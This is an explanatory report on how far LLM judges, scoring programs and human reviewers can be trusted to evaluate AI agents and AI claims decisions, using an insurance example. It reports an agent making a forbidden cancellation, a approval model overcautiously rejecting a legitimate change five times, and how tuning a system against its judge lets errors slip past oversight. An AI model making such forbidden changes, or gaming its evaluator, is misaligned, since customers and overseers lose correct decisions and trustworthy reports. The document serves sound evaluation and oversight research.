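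For each task, the rule needs only a yes or no from the answer key. Im calls it the boundary evaluator and meant it as a minimum standard for other evaluators to beat.

In one episode, the agent cancelled a reservation at a customer's request, although the policy did not allow the cancellation. The conversation ended politely. The judge passed the episode, but final-state scoring and the rule both failed it.

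The judge gave the same verdict on both readings in 98.2 per cent of episodes, but agreed with final-state scoring in only 56.2 per cent. In nearly all the disagreements, the judge was more lenient than final-state scoring. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that final-state scoring failed, and failed only 17 of the 1,153 that final-state scoring passed.

Final-state scoring can itself be wrong, so two people independently labelled 120 of the episodes without seeing any evaluator's verdict. They answered three questions about each: whether the agent handled the task correctly, whether it complied with the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone. Im weighted the labelled episodes to represent all 2,160.

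For the first question, the paper reports false passes and false fails as shares of all episodes. After weighting, the people judged 56.8 per cent of episodes correct and 43.2 per cent wrong. The judge's false passes made up 39.9 per cent of all episodes, so its false pass rate, the share of wrong episodes it passed, was 39.9 / 43.2, or about 92 per cent.

| Evaluator | Agreement with people on the task | False passes, share of all episodes | False pass rate | False fails, share of all episodes | False fail rate |
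|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-state scoring | 81.8% | 7.0% | 16% | 11.2% | 20% |
| Judge | 58.4% | 39.9% | 92% | 1.8% | 3% |
| Judge with policy | 62.2% | 37.8% | 88% | 0.0% | 0% |
| One-bit rule | 76.6% | 21.6% | 50% | 1.9% | 3% |

The judge agreed with the people barely more often than an evaluator that passed every episode without reading it, which would have agreed with them 56.8 per cent of the time.

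The 120 episodes included 11 forbidden writes, in which the agent changed the database when it should have left it alone. The judge passed all 11, with or without the policy. It had read shortened transcripts, so Im repeated the test with full ones, and the judge then passed 10 without the policy and 11 with it. He also tried two stronger models on the full transcripts:

| Evaluator | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Wrong decisions about changing the database that it failed (of 53) | Fully correct episodes that it failed (of 55) |
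|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| One-bit rule | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| Final-state scoring | 0 | 40 | 9 |

The policy made GPT-5.6 Sol much stricter, but it marked as failures 40 of the 55 episodes in which the agent had done everything right. Without the policy, the model was more balanced and agreed with the people on the task in 73.7 per cent of episodes, compared with 76.6 per cent for the rule. The difference was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval was too wide to show that the model and the rule are equally good.

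The rule was certain to catch all 11 forbidden writes because of how they were defined. An episode counted as a forbidden write only if the people judged the agent's decision wrong and the agent had made a change that the answer key didn't call for. The rule fails every episode that meets the second condition. The 53 wrong decisions are a fairer test, and the rule caught 24 of them. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the task called for a change, but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time.

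The rule was also given information that the judge was not, namely whether the database should change. A company can specify this in advance for some kinds of request. For instance, a question about opening hours should never alter a booking. But whether the travel insurer should pay for a lost suitcase depends on the individual claim, so the rule would need as input the same answer the insurer is trying to find. The insurer could use such a rule for claims on policies that ended before the trip, which it should never pay, but not for most contested denials.

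The human labels have limits too. The two labellers were Im and a colleague at the same company. They agreed reasonably well on whether the task was handled correctly (kappa 0.69), less well on whether the database should have changed (0.48), and least on compliance with the policy (0.317). When they narrowed the compliance criterion to the final outcome and labelled that question again, raw agreement rose from 65 to 74 per cent, but kappa was still only 0.306 because both answered "compliant" more often. None of the four evaluators in the main run did better on this question than a rule that always answers "compliant", so the study can't rank them on it.

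The two people met to settle their remaining disagreements, which affected 80 of the 360 labels. When Im left out all 80, the main results on the task and on database changes stayed the same. The sample of forbidden writes is small, though. Even if the 11 cases were independent, a judge that wrongly passed all of them might have an underlying false pass rate as low as about 72 per cent on such cases. The main run also used a small judge model, and all the judges came from one company. An insurer with a newer model should test that model rather than rely on these error rates.

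### Consistent verdicts and correct ones

An oracle is repeatable if it gives the same verdict when it judges the same case again, and valid if its verdicts match what they are supposed to measure. A judge that passes everything is perfectly repeatable, but its false pass rate is 100 per cent.

The judge agreed with itself 98.2 per cent of the time partly because it passed most episodes (2,065 of 2,160, or 95.6 per cent). A judge that ignored the transcripts and passed episodes at random at that rate would still agree with itself about 92 per cent of the time.

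Asking a model judge the same question repeatedly removes only the random part of its error. If the judge overlooks the baggage receipt every time it reads the suitcase file, the majority verdict from 100 runs will be as wrong as the verdict from one. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes research in which two small judges gave highly repeatable verdicts but agreed only weakly with a panel of human raters.

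Agreement between different judges can mislead in the same way. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) had six models judge plans for calling software tools, such as looking up a contract and then sending a notice. Each judge scored the choice of tools, their inputs, their order, and whether the plan covered the whole request. The researchers compared these scores with those of a program that had the correct plan. Pairs of judges gave identical scores 79 per cent of the time when they could see the correct plan too, and 93 per cent of the time when they couldn't.

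The judges had not become more accurate. When the prompt didn't include the correct plan, they were instructed to give full marks by default, so they gave good and bad plans similar scores. When the researchers lowered the default to half marks, accuracy on difficult requests improved by 4 to 6 percentage points for the two weakest planning models, which made the most mistakes, and by at most 1 point for the others. An insurer that uses the prompt "assume the denial is correct unless you find an error" may get high agreement for the same reason.

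### When the judge knows the answer

The judge in Clark and colleagues' benchmark did far better than the judge in the customer-service study. The researchers know the true cause of every failure because they put the fault there. Their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, receives a description of that cause, the agent's diagnosis, and nine yes-or-no questions, three on each of these points:

- whether the diagnosis names the component where the failure began, and not one that failed as a consequence
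- whether it identifies what went wrong, including details such as an incorrect port number
- whether it describes the extent of the failure, without blaming healthy components or leaving out affected ones

A diagnosis passes with at least seven answers of "yes". A diagnosis that fails all three questions on one point can therefore not pass.

An expert independently labelled 100 diagnoses, and the judge agreed with the expert on 95 of them (kappa 0.90). Two other models using the same checklist agreed with the expert less, with kappas of 0.70 for GPT-5.4 and 0.76 for Kimi K2.5, but agreed much more closely with each other (0.94). Clark and colleagues take this as evidence that the checklist matters more than the choice of model. It also means that the two models often disagreed with the expert on the same cases. Because only one expert labelled the diagnoses, we don't know how closely a second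 would have agreed.

*AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents remember long tasks, reports a similar result. Its judge compared each answer with a reference answer and matched human labels in 92.67 per cent of 300 cases. The judge passed 7 of the 95 answers people had marked wrong and failed 15 of the 205 they had marked correct, so both error rates were about 7 per cent.

These judges had an easier task than the judge in the customer-service study. They only had to compare two short texts to decide whether a diagnosis named the same component as the true cause. The customer-service judge had to work out from a long conversation what the agent should have done, then detect that the agent had done something else. In *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), models that had answered a question wrongly could still judge other answers to it accurately once they had the right one.

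The reference probably explains much of the gap, but the two studies also used different judge models and prompts. One asked nine narrow questions, and the other asked for a single overall verdict. Verma and colleagues found a smaller and less consistent effect when they compared the same judges with and without a reference. When one open model, QwQ-32B, judged the plans of a small Llama model, its agreement with the program fell from 94 per cent on easy requests to 84 per cent on hard ones if it saw the correct plan, and from 91 to 77 per cent if it didn't. But seeing the correct plan made GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro slightly worse on average, by 1.5 and 3.9 points. They marked down plans that would have worked as well but put the steps in a different order. For the insurer, that would be like failing a sound referral because the reference label says "deny".

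A judge may also disregard the reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges often do this when the answer conflicts with what the model learned in training. If the policy defines "unattended" more narrowly than most insurers do, a judge might apply the usual meaning even when given the correct verdict.

Narrow questions help in only some cases. Verma and colleagues found that scoring each criterion separately made one judge 4.8 to 6.5 points more accurate than giving a free-form answer. For another pairing of judge and planning model, separate scores were 3.9 points more accurate on easy requests but slightly less accurate on hard ones.

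### What the insurer can give a judge

The insurer has no reference for a live denial. If it had one, it could compare the AI step's decision with it. But it can supply a reference for prepared claims and for the free text that goes with a decision. For instance, if the senior handler has recorded why a denial was correct, a model judge can check whether the letter to the traveller gives the same reason.

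For other denials, the insurer can at least give the judge more evidence. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 516 recorded runs of agents searching the web, managing files and databases, or using office programs. Some judges read only the record, while others could also search the web or inspect the files the agent had left behind. Judges were scored by F1, which combines precision (the share of runs a judge passes that really succeeded) with recall (the share of successful runs it passes). Access to tools raised GPT-5 mini's score from 59 to 72 and DeepSeek V3.2's from 64 to 77. GPT-5 mini gained 31 points on presentations but only 2 on one type of database task. These scores are still modest, since a judge that passed every run would score 67 if half the runs had succeeded.

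Cutting out evidence can do as much harm. In some of Im's episodes, a model had to approve each database change before the agent made it. To save space, the program showed the model only the first 800 characters of each message. In one case, the status of a customer's order appeared at character 950. The model rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly because it couldn't see confirmation of the order's status, and the customer never got the change.

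*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a small study of an assistant that answers students' policy questions, suggests that a judge may also be better at some criteria than others. The judge had the passages the assistant had used. Its kappa with human raters was 0.40 on whether an answer was grounded in those passages, but only 0.14 on whether the answer was correct. It also rated correctness more generously than they did.

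The travel insurer should therefore ask its judge questions that the documents can answer, such as "Which document shows who had the bag when it disappeared?", and let it look up the airline's baggage records. It can send questions about the meaning of "unattended" to a handler. Before measuring the judge's error rates, the insurer can still use the verdicts to decide which denials a handler should read first. In the customer-service study, final-state scoring agreed with 78 of the judge's 95 fails, but with only 1,136 of its 2,065 passes. If the insurer's judge performed similarly, the denials it failed would be worth a handler's review, but a pass would be little reason to trust a denial.

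## Keeping the oracle independent

If the AI step and a second claims system each get 500 of the 10,000 claims wrong and err independently, both are wrong on 25 claims. A handler who reads only the claims on which they disagree therefore finds the other 475 of the AI step's mistakes. If their errors instead have a correlation of 0.4, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they err on exactly the same claims, both are wrong on 215 claims and the handler finds only 285 mistakes. Each system is as accurate as before, but the second now agrees with 43 per cent of the AI step's mistakes instead of 5 per cent.

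An oracle is conditionally independent of a system if, once the truth about a case is fixed, an error by the system makes an error by the oracle no more likely. Among cases with the same true answer,

P(both err) = P(system errs) × P(oracle errs).

*A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* (Menten and Lesaffre, 2015) states the same condition for medical tests. Among patients who have the disease, the probability of any combination of results is the product of the probabilities of the separate results, and the same holds among patients who don't have it. The two groups are treated separately because two accurate checkers will agree on most cases simply by being right, which does no harm. The insurer needs to know whether they also tend to be wrong on the same cases.

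### A typhoid test that looks better than it is

Doctors usually diagnose typhoid by growing the bacteria from a patient's blood. This blood culture almost never finds typhoid in someone who doesn't have it, but it detects only about half of those who do. In *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, Storey, Huang and colleagues (2015) worked out what happens when researchers use blood culture as the reference for a new test. In their constructed example, the new test really detects 80 per cent of typhoid patients.

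If the culture detects typhoid in 100 of 200 patients who have it, the researchers can't identify the 100 it misses. They therefore calculate the new test's detection rate from only the 100 patients the culture detects.

| | Detected by the new test, of the 100 the culture caught | Detected by the new test, of the 100 the culture missed | Measured detection rate | True detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
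| Independent errors | 80 | 80 | 80% | 80% |
| Errors correlated at 0.4 | 96 | 64 | 96% | 80% |

The second row follows from the definition of correlation. If the tests detect shares s and t of the patients, a correlation of r adds r × √(s(1 − s) × t(1 − t)) to the share that both detect. Here that is 0.4 × √(0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 8 percentage points. Both tests therefore detect 96 of the 200 patients, which is 48 per cent instead of 40 per cent. A plausible cause is that both tests more easily detect patients with more bacteria in their blood.

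In an insurance workflow, the patients correspond to 200 valid claims, the new test to the AI step, and the culture to an oracle that recognises a claim as valid only if the file contains a neat, legible receipt. The AI step pays 160 of the 200 claims, or 80 per cent. Neat receipts also make claims easier for the AI step, so it pays 96 of the 100 claims that the oracle recognises but only 64 of the other 100. The insurer would therefore report that it pays 96 per cent of valid claims. The AI step wrongly denies 36 of the 100 claims without neat receipts, and the oracle counts all 36 denials as correct.

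Dependence between an oracle and a system doesn't always inflate the system's measured accuracy by a predictable amount. Storey and colleagues also tried a reference that is right about 85 per cent of patients with typhoid and 85 per cent of those without. With independent errors, the new test's measured detection rate was only 51.0 per cent, because the new test correctly cleared many healthy patients whom the reference had classified as ill. With a correlation of 0.7, the measured rate was 78.6 per cent, close to the true rate of 80 per cent. But the measured share of healthy patients cleared by the test then rose to 98.3 per cent, compared with a true share of 90 per cent. An insurer therefore can't apply a standard correction for dependence, and the usual formulas for correcting an oracle's errors assume that those errors are independent of the system's.

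### When the oracle sees the AI's answer

Hiding the AI step's decision from reviewers takes more than deleting one field, because the decision may also appear in the claim's status, the letter to the traveller or a summary the AI step wrote for the file. A model judge asked whether a denial is correct has the AI step's decision in its input from the start.

As with handlers, the judge should record which actions would be acceptable before seeing the decision. A program then compares that answer with what the AI step did. Anyone who needs to assess the denial letter can do so afterwards. The insurer should also record who saw what and when. Storey and colleagues checked whether the people reading each reference result knew the new test's result, but they couldn't tell for many of the published studies.

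The AI's answer can also influence the labels through second readings. Suppose a handler disagrees with 130 of the AI step's 1,000 denials. A senior colleague re-reads those 130 for the insurer and decides that 30 of the denials were correct, so the recorded error rate falls from 13 to 10 per cent. If the colleague had also re-read the 870 denials the handler agreed with, and found 40 of them wrong, the rate would have been 14 per cent. When only the disagreements are re-read, any label that changes will change to match the AI step's answer, so here too the second reading should include a random sample of the agreements.

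The system under test must not help make the reference label. Storey and colleagues advise against including a new test in the combined reference that researchers will use to evaluate it. An insurer would break this rule if it set the reference label by a majority vote of two handlers and the AI step.

### The same data or the same mistaken rule

An oracle that takes a date from the AI step's summary, or from the same faulty scan of the claim form, will repeat any misreading. The oracle should take important facts from another source, such as the airline's baggage records, or at least from the original image.

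A mistaken specification does similar damage. The team that wrote the AI step's instructions might have misread the policy and told the step to treat lost luggage as unattended. If they paste the same sentence into the model judge's prompt, the judge will confirm every denial that follows from it. The AI step and the oracle must both follow the policy, because it defines a correct decision, but they needn't share one person's interpretation of it. Someone who has not seen the AI step's instructions should write the oracle's rules from the policy.

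An oracle written as a separate program can still share inputs with the system it checks. In *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI*, Atkinson (2026) evaluates systems that recommend one of five actions for a university student: a tutor's call, extra course material, a reminder, a lighter workload or no action. The oracle is a short fixed rule that, for example, assigns a tutor's call to every student with a score below 40. It uses six facts about the student. Five of them, including the score and how late the student submits work, are also among the systems' 12 inputs.

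The sixth fact, which the systems don't receive, is whether the student eventually passed. It hardly affects the labels, so it gives the oracle little independent evidence. In the rule as printed, a pass leads to "no action" only if the student also has a score of at least 60 and submits work within three days. Most students who meet those two conditions but fail the course get "no action" anyway, because it is the default. The exceptions are those with a score below 65 and little online activity, and those repeating the course with a heavy workload.

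Atkinson trained two models on labels from this rule, and both matched it in 99.8 per cent of cases on day 14 of the course. A system that always recommended no action would have matched it about nine times in ten. Atkinson points out that the models were tested on different students from those used in training, which is good evidence that they didn't just memorise cases. But the same rule labelled both groups, so the agreement shows that the models learned to reproduce the rule from the facts it uses, as Atkinson acknowledges. It doesn't show that the rule's recommendations are good, or that a student needed no help when the rule recommended no action.

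The same limit applies to the paper's main criticism of GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. On day 56, GPT-4o recommended action for about 73 per cent of students, while the rule recommended it for 30 per cent. Atkinson calls the extra recommendations unnecessary, which is true only if the rule is right. The paper also gives two figures for how often GPT-4o agreed with the rule that day, 89.8 and 51.9 per cent. The higher figure is impossible because recommendation rates that far apart allow agreement in at most 57 per cent of cases.

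An insurer could still use such an oracle to check that its AI step applies a settled rule consistently, but it would need evidence that did not come from the rule to learn whether the rule is good.

### Programs written separately

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether careful separation is enough when the specification is sound. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with one another and answered their questions by email to avoid giving unintended hints. They had also rewritten the specification to remove ambiguities that an earlier experiment had exposed.

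They then ran all 27 programs on a million randomly generated inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th, the "gold" program, which had already been through several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. But the programs failed together far more often than independent programs would have, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Knight and Leveson reject the model of independent failures at the 99 per cent confidence level, in a passage that Ganssle, an engineer, quotes on his blog.

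As far as anyone knows, the students did not copy from one another. When the researchers asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. People working alone can make the same mistake because they find the same part of a task difficult. Similarly, a claim with contradictory documents may be difficult in the same way for an AI step and a handler.

The gold program was itself an oracle, and it might have shared a fault with the other 27 programs. Knight and Leveson considered this very unlikely and pointed out that a shared fault would only strengthen their conclusion, since they would have missed some shared failures. In two earlier experiments, the researchers had no such outside check and treated an output as correct whenever two versions agreed, so they couldn't have detected a mistake that both versions shared.

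The experiment used one programming problem, and the programmers were students. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. Two programs can also fail on the same input with different wrong outputs, which a comparison would still reveal. This protects less when the choice is between approving and denying, because two wrong answers are then always the same.

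Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. An insurer is better placed to test the assumption because its AI step makes mistakes often enough to count them. The question has also become more practical because, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have started experimenting again with many versions of a program now that language models have made them cheap to write.

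### Judges that make the same mistakes

An insurer whose AI step uses one company's language model might take its judge from another company. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how much such models differ, using 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard. Each question had three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choice.

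Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong options seem plausible to anyone. But models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than other models did. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even after the researchers accounted for which company made them. A more accurate judge may therefore share more of the AI step's remaining mistakes.

Kim and colleagues then used individual models as judges, treating each one's answers as the answer key for the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, often most of all those from its own company, because it marked shared wrong answers as right. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were mistaken. An insurer that upgrades its AI step but keeps the old judge could therefore see the measured error rate rise while its decisions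 improve.

Adding judges helps less than one might expect. Suppose each judge's error on a case counts as 1 or 0, with variance v. The average error of k independent judges has variance v / k. If every pair of judges has an error correlation of r, the variance is (v / k) × (1 + (k − 1)r). The panel then gives as much information as n independent judges, where

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Kohli (2026) applied this to nine models from seven families in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The models judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. As k grows, n approaches 1 / r, which is about 2.6 here, so even a hundred judges with this average correlation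 would be equivalent to fewer than three independent votes.

The panel's majority verdict was right in 72.0 per cent of cases, and the best single judge in 71.8 per cent. In Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same individual error rates, the majority was right in about 94 per cent. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1 per cent of them, compared with about 0.02 per cent expected from independent judges.

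Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80 per cent of people gave the same answer, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. Choosing judges from different companies barely helped, since their correlations averaged 0.39, compared with about 0.44 for judges from the same company. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

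Newer models are more accurate, but their mistakes may overlap even more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared panels of judges on the same 400 pairs of chatbot answers, where one answer in each pair was known to be better:

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
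| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The panel of eleven had the most effective votes but was slightly less accurate than the three leading models, because the small models made many mistakes of their own. On a separate set of 300 pairs about safety, the panel of eleven was the most accurate, at 71.3 per cent against 68.0 for the three. The number of effective votes measures how much independent information a panel provides. Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict how often the majority will be right.

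A judge built on a different principle may not help either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. They checked how three ordinary language models had judged the items where Jev was most confident in a wrong answer. In 96.0 per cent of those verdicts, the language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev, compared with 50.3 per cent expected if the errors were independent. The human raters may have followed unwritten conventions that none of the models knew, which would also make the models appear wrong together. An insurer whose handlers have unwritten habits would see the same effect on its measured error rate.

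The insurer should measure the overlap instead of inferring it from company names. With a set of claims whose labels it trusts, it can calculate the correlation between the AI step's errors and the judge's. In Kohli's data, the number of effective votes settled after about 200 cases, though an insurer whose systems rarely err would need more. If the correlation is high, the insurer should pay for the airline's records or a handler's time before paying for another model.

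### Reviewers who gain from a good score

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps Americans with low incomes buy food. State agencies decide who qualifies and how much they receive. The Congressional Research Service's *Errors and Fraud in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* (2018) describes the national payment error rate as the most frequently cited measure of how accurate these decisions are. State staff carried out the quality reviews used to calculate the rate, under federal oversight, and states with good results could win bonuses.

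The Food and Nutrition Service, the federal agency in charge, announced an error rate of 3.80 per cent for the 2011 fiscal year, the lowest in the programme's history. The inspector general of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) later audited how the agency and the states had arrived at the rates for 2011 and 2012, using a sample of eight states (USDA Office of Inspector General, *FNS Quality Control Process for SNAP Error Rate*, 2015). According to the inspector general's summary, all eight had used outside consultants and "error review committees" to reduce the errors that their own reviewers found. State staff also treated error cases inconsistently, and federal oversight was inadequate. The inspector general concluded that the official error rate was too low. The Food and Nutrition Service had concerns about the audit but agreed to corrective action on 10 of its recommendations.

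USDA had meanwhile begun to review all 53 state and territorial agencies, and found problems with the data in 42 of them. As a result, it could not calculate a national error rate for 2015, according to USDA's *SNAP Payment Error Rates*. It published rates for only the 11 agencies whose data it could validate. Agri-Pulse's *States fiddle with SNAP error rates to win bonuses from USDA*, a news report based on internal USDA documents, says that the department also withheld $31 million in state bonuses for 2013 and 2014 at the Justice Department's request during an investigation. The documents refer to "biased practices" in the 42 agencies, but some of those agencies may have been careless rather than dishonest.

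A committee that examines only the cases marked as errors can remove errors from the count but can't add any that were missed, and the same is true of the senior colleague who re-reads only the disagreements. Each case the committee clears lowers the reported error rate, even if the sample was random and the committee had a plausible reason for clearing it.

The travel insurer would run the same risk if the manager responsible for the AI step also chose the reviewers and received a bonus for a low error rate. Another department, such as internal audit, should draw the sample, appoint the reviewers and store their first labels where nobody can change them. The insurer should pay reviewers by the file, whatever they find. An outside handler should re-read a random share of both the passes and the fails, and the insurer should report how many labels changed in each direction. The board should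 ask for an explanation if, for example, 20 fails became passes and no passes became fails.

### Why a tuned system needs a second oracle

An oracle that starts out independent can lose its independence as the insurer uses it. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 denials are wrong, and a model judge catches 80 of them and passes 20. Engineers study the 80 and change the AI step until it decides all of them correctly. If nothing else has changed, 20 of the next 1,000 denials will be wrong, all of the kind that the judge passes. The judge is the same, but its false pass rate has risen from 20 to 100 per cent. It finds no wrong denials, while the true error rate is 2 per cent.

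Knight and Leveson guarded against a similar effect by giving each program its own set of 200 test cases to pass before the main experiment. A common set would have filtered the same faults out of all the programs, and the researchers wanted to know which faults the programs would share without that filtering.

Tuning can also cause the judge to miss more mistakes. If engineers try 50 versions of the AI step's instructions and keep the one with the best score, they may pick a version whose denial letters are worded in a way the judge is more likely to accept. The score would then improve even if the AI step denied as many valid claims as before.

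The insurer therefore needs a second oracle that nobody has used to improve the system. It should rely on different evidence, for example by having handlers read the original files and telephone the airline. If the same judge assesses 1,000 new denials, it will overlook the same kinds of mistake, just as Atkinson's new students were still labelled by the old rule. The second oracle can be slow and expensive because the insurer needs it for only a few hundred cases, after the engineers have settled on a version.

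The engineers must not see the held-back labels, or even repeated scores based on them. If they submit ten versions and keep the one that the handlers rate best, they are tuning against the handlers too. The evaluation plan should specify how many times the insurer may consult the second oracle, and who may do it. If the AI step fails, the engineers can study the held-back cases to find out why, but the insurer then needs new ones for the next test. The insurer should also remeasure the everyday judge's error rates for the new version, since Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of model and judge against trusted answers.

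## Testing the oracle before using it

Even an independent oracle can be wrong. A handler may misread a file, and a checking program may contain a bug. Before using an oracle on real denials, the insurer should test it on cases where the right verdict is already known.

### Cases with known answers

A known-answer control is a prepared case whose correct verdict the tester knows in advance. Suppose a program scores the AI step on practice claims by comparing the claims database and the letter to the traveller with an expected result. The insurer could start with these controls:

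| What the program receives | Verdict it should return |
|---|---|
| The AI step did nothing, and the claim is still open | Fail |
| The letter promises 400 euros, but the database shows no payment | Fail |
| The AI step did exactly what the expected result requires | Pass |
| The AI step referred a claim with altered receipts, where the reference label is "deny or refer" | Pass |
| The letter says "EUR 400.00" where the expected result says "400 euros" | Pass |

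The first two controls catch a program that passes answers it should reject. If the third fails, the program and the expected result are probably incompatible. The last two catch a program that accepts only one form of a right answer.

The way a scoring program reads replies can change the scores substantially. In *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems*, Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026) had three language models label 100 short texts by sentiment. Llama-2-13b scored 58 per cent when the program compared each whole reply with the expected label, and 91 per cent when it first extracted the label from the same replies. Extraction also raised Qwen2.5-14B from 90 to 96 per cent, which put it ahead of the previous leader, Llama-3.1-8B, which stayed at 93. With only 100 texts, however, the differences after extraction were not statistically significant.

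Human reviewers need controls as well. Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* describes a test in which specialists with doctoral-level training checked claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields. Amazon had mixed in claims whose answers it knew, and the specialists were right about only 60.8 per cent of those known claims. The insurer can likewise hide old, settled insurance claims among its handlers' files. The handlers shouldn't be able to recognise these, or they may take more care with them than with the rest.

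### Verdicts of "unknown" and "error"

An oracle that can only return "pass" or "fail" has to return one of them even when the record it needs is missing. AuditKIT, Arora and colleagues' evaluation library, allows an oracle four verdicts: success, failure, unknown and error. "Unknown" means the oracle lacked the evidence to decide. "Error" means the check itself broke down, for example because a model judge returned a reply that the program couldn't interpret.

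The insurer needs to distinguish a missing airline baggage record from a garbled reply by the judge because they require different responses. Someone can request the missing record, but a garbled reply means someone has to fix the program and run it again.

AuditKIT also records whether each kind of evidence was available. A log with no telephone calls is evidence that the AI step never called the airline only if the logging program records calls.

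Suppose an oracle passes 150 of 200 practice claims, fails 20, and returns "unknown" or "error" for 30. The success rate is 75 per cent of all the claims but 88 per cent of the 170 decided ones. AuditKIT reports both figures. The insurer should also report a range of 75 to 90 per cent, because the undecided claims could all be failures or all be passes. It should also test that the oracle returns "unknown" and "error" when it should, by deleting the final record of one practice claim and garbling the judge's reply for another.

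### Planting defects

The insurer can plant mistakes in the decisions it gives the oracle. It might take 50 old claims with settled answers and replace each decision with a wrong one. If the oracle passes 5 of these, its false pass rate on planted mistakes is 10 per cent. Real mistakes may be harder to spot than invented ones, so the insurer should copy the kinds of mistake the AI step has already made.

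Planting mistakes in the oracle can also show whether the controls would detect a broken one. Software testers do this to ordinary programs and call it mutation testing. In an October 2026 audit, Junjie Chen applied it to τ-bench's reward function, the program that decides whether each run succeeded. τ-bench is the predecessor of τ²-bench.

Chen used three groups of known-answer controls: runs that should fail, a reference solution that should pass, and an acceptable alternative spelling. Five further checks concerned the records:

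- Scoring a run must leave the database unchanged.
- Scoring the same run twice must give the same verdict and leave the same database.
- The order in which the program scores the runs must not affect the verdicts.
- If scoring crashes halfway, the program must restore the database and report the crash.
- After a session ends, the database must still be as the agent left it.

Chen then planted seven kinds of defect, one at a time. In three of them, the program never restored the records after scoring, restored them only if scoring succeeded, or left out the list of the agent's actions when restoring them. In the other four, the program gave verdicts that depended on the order of scoring, passed every run, ignored the database, or rejected harmless differences in wording.

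Chen tried 21 variants of these defects on each of three targets: the retail and airline parts of τ-bench and a small artificial test. In 6 of the 63 combinations, Chen couldn't show that the altered oracle behaved differently from the original. The checks detected 54 of the other 57 and raised no false alarms on a sound version of the oracle.

All three misses came from the same variant, an oracle that hides its own crashes. The check for crashes detected none and recorded "not applicable". An insurer that runs such checks should find out why a check didn't apply before treating it as passed. The rate of 54 in 57 applies only to defects that Chen thought of and wrote.

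Both types of check were necessary. An oracle that passes everything can leave the records intact, so only a control that should fail will expose it. An oracle can also return the right verdict but damage the records, as happened in τ-bench.

### A scoring program that changed the records

τ-bench's reward function takes a fingerprint of the agent's database, then resets the database and runs the reference solution to get the correct final state. It compares that state with the fingerprint. The verdict is correct, but the function never restores the agent's database.

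Chen's harness, the software that ran the experiments, scored each episode separately after the session ended. By then the database held the reference solution, so the harness compared the reference solution with itself. An agent that said goodbye without changing anything would pass the database check even if the customer had asked for a refund.

Chen attributes the failure to the combination of the benchmark's unsafe side effect and the second scoring by Chen's harness. The benchmark's own runner uses the first verdict and doesn't read the database again, so it was unaffected. The audit therefore gives no reason to think that success rates produced with that runner are inflated.

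Chen couldn't regenerate the 4,320 recorded episodes, because the models give different answers each time, but could replay the agents' recorded actions on a clean database. With the replay, the number of episodes that passed the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883, and measured success fell from 94.3 to 65.5 per cent.

The replay also had to pass a known-answer test. In 137 episodes, the agent had run out of steps and the faulty code had never run, so the original labels were already correct. The replay reproduced all 137 labels. It also reproduced all 33,402 recorded responses from the agents' tools, character for character.

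The four agents lost between 24 and 34 percentage points each, so no single adjustment applied to all four would have corrected the scores. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored highest under the faulty labels, at 98.0 per cent, but ranked third under the corrected ones.

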